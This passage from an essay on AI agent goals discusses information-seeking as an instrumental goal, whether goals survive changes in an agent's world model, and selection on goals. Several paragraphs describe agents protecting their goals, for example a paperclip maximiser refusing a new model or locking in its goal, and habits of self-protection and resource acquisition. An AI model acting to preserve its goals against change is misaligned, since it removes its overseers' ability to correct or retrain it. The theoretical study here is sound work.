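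Agents with many different goals will seek information as a means to those goals. Bostrom describes the standard way to value information, which is to compare the best expected result the agent can get with it and without it. On this measure, information that can't affect any decision is worth nothing, however many bits it contains. A paperclip maximiser would try to learn where to find steel, but not what is in an unlabelled urn whose contents don't affect paperclip production. Widespread curiosity would therefore be poor evidence that agents had information goals.

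A habit of seeking information might outlast the goal it served. Gillis recalls an anarchist's warning that people's strategies tend to become ends in themselves, and something similar might happen in an agent whose training rewarded exploration. If its original goal broke, the habit of exploring could still guide its actions. This seems to be the most plausible way that surviving could make information goals common. But the same agent would probably also have habits of acquiring resources and protecting itself, which are useful for many goals too, and we would need a reason to expect exploration to prevail over them.

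Designers or natural selection could also replace an agent's goal. A designer whose change-collecting robot crashed would want it to collect change again. Selection would favour whatever kept agents in existence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Such an organism should be curious when curiosity helps it survive and flourish. KL-KSA found the reward dispenser in the maze and ignored it, and would have died if the dispenser had held its food.

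Kiefer discusses a theory that reverses this order, in which agents want to explore as many states and actions as possible and seek food because death would end the exploration. Kiefer argues that these agents seem to pursue goals only because the theory contains a hidden survival instinct.

Even if selection acted only on whether goals survived changes of model, it would favor goals about observations as much as information goals. Suppose that 20 of 100 agents have information goals, 40 have goals about observations and 40 have goals about objects. Each change of model breaks half of the remaining goals about objects, and the agents with those broken goals crash. After three changes, 65 agents are left. The share with information goals has risen from 20 percent to 31 percent, and the share with goals about observations has risen from 40 percent to 62 percent. The ratio of observation goals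 to information goals stays at two to one, however many changes follow. Replacing the sensors could change that ratio, unless designers kept the reward channels the same.

In the review, Kosoy conjectures another kind of convergence, in which advanced minds come to share a common type. Kosoy's best guess about that type is infra-Bayesian physicalism. These minds would reason in similar ways, and their goals would all be about computations but could still vary widely.

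### Repairing the goal or protecting it

This argument assumes that object-level goals break when an agent's world model changes. Wei Dai hoped that someone might find a general procedure for translating an agent's goal from any ontology to any other. Such a procedure would remove most of the supposed advantage of information goals. Dai also took seriously the possibility that no principled procedure exists, since the human world model did not evolve to fit physics. One reader replied that there were more likely to be too many acceptable translations than none. Either outcome would be a problem, but an agent with too many translations could at least pick one and keep pursuing its goal.

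Wentworth and Lorell give some reason for optimism about particular concepts. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so people must already largely agree on what a word might refer to. Their theorem also covers systems in which some features last while everything else is scrambled. If someone shuffles a deck of cards thoroughly, the old order gives no information about the new one except which cards it contains. The set of cards is therefore a natural latent between the two orders, and an agent that wanted the deck to contain four aces could keep its goal under any model that meets the theorem's conditions.

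An agent might also protect its goal before adopting a new model. By Häggström's argument, a paperclip maximiser has a reason to do this, because it expects to make fewer paperclips if its goal breaks. It could translate its goal first or refuse the new model. But refusing might deprive it of science it needs, as Gillis argues, and it can't prepare a translation into a theory nobody has thought of yet. De Blanc suggested translating the goal into every candidate ontology before switching the agent on, but that requires a list of the candidates.

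A simpler defence is to keep the old model for judging outcomes and use the new one for prediction. Dai thinks people do roughly this. They still think in terms of people and objects, and use physics when it helps them predict something. They can try to avoid pain without first deciding which patterns of particles constitute it. A paperclip maximiser could use quantum mechanics to design a better factory and still count paperclips with its old model.

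This weakens Gillis's claim that a mind with fixed values can't do radical science, since the science and the values can use different models. Using separate models works only while the agent can still use the old one to identify what it cares about. Dai doubts that the human version would work in a future where people could make vast numbers of copies of themselves or merge into group minds, because the old model wouldn't show where one person ended and another began.
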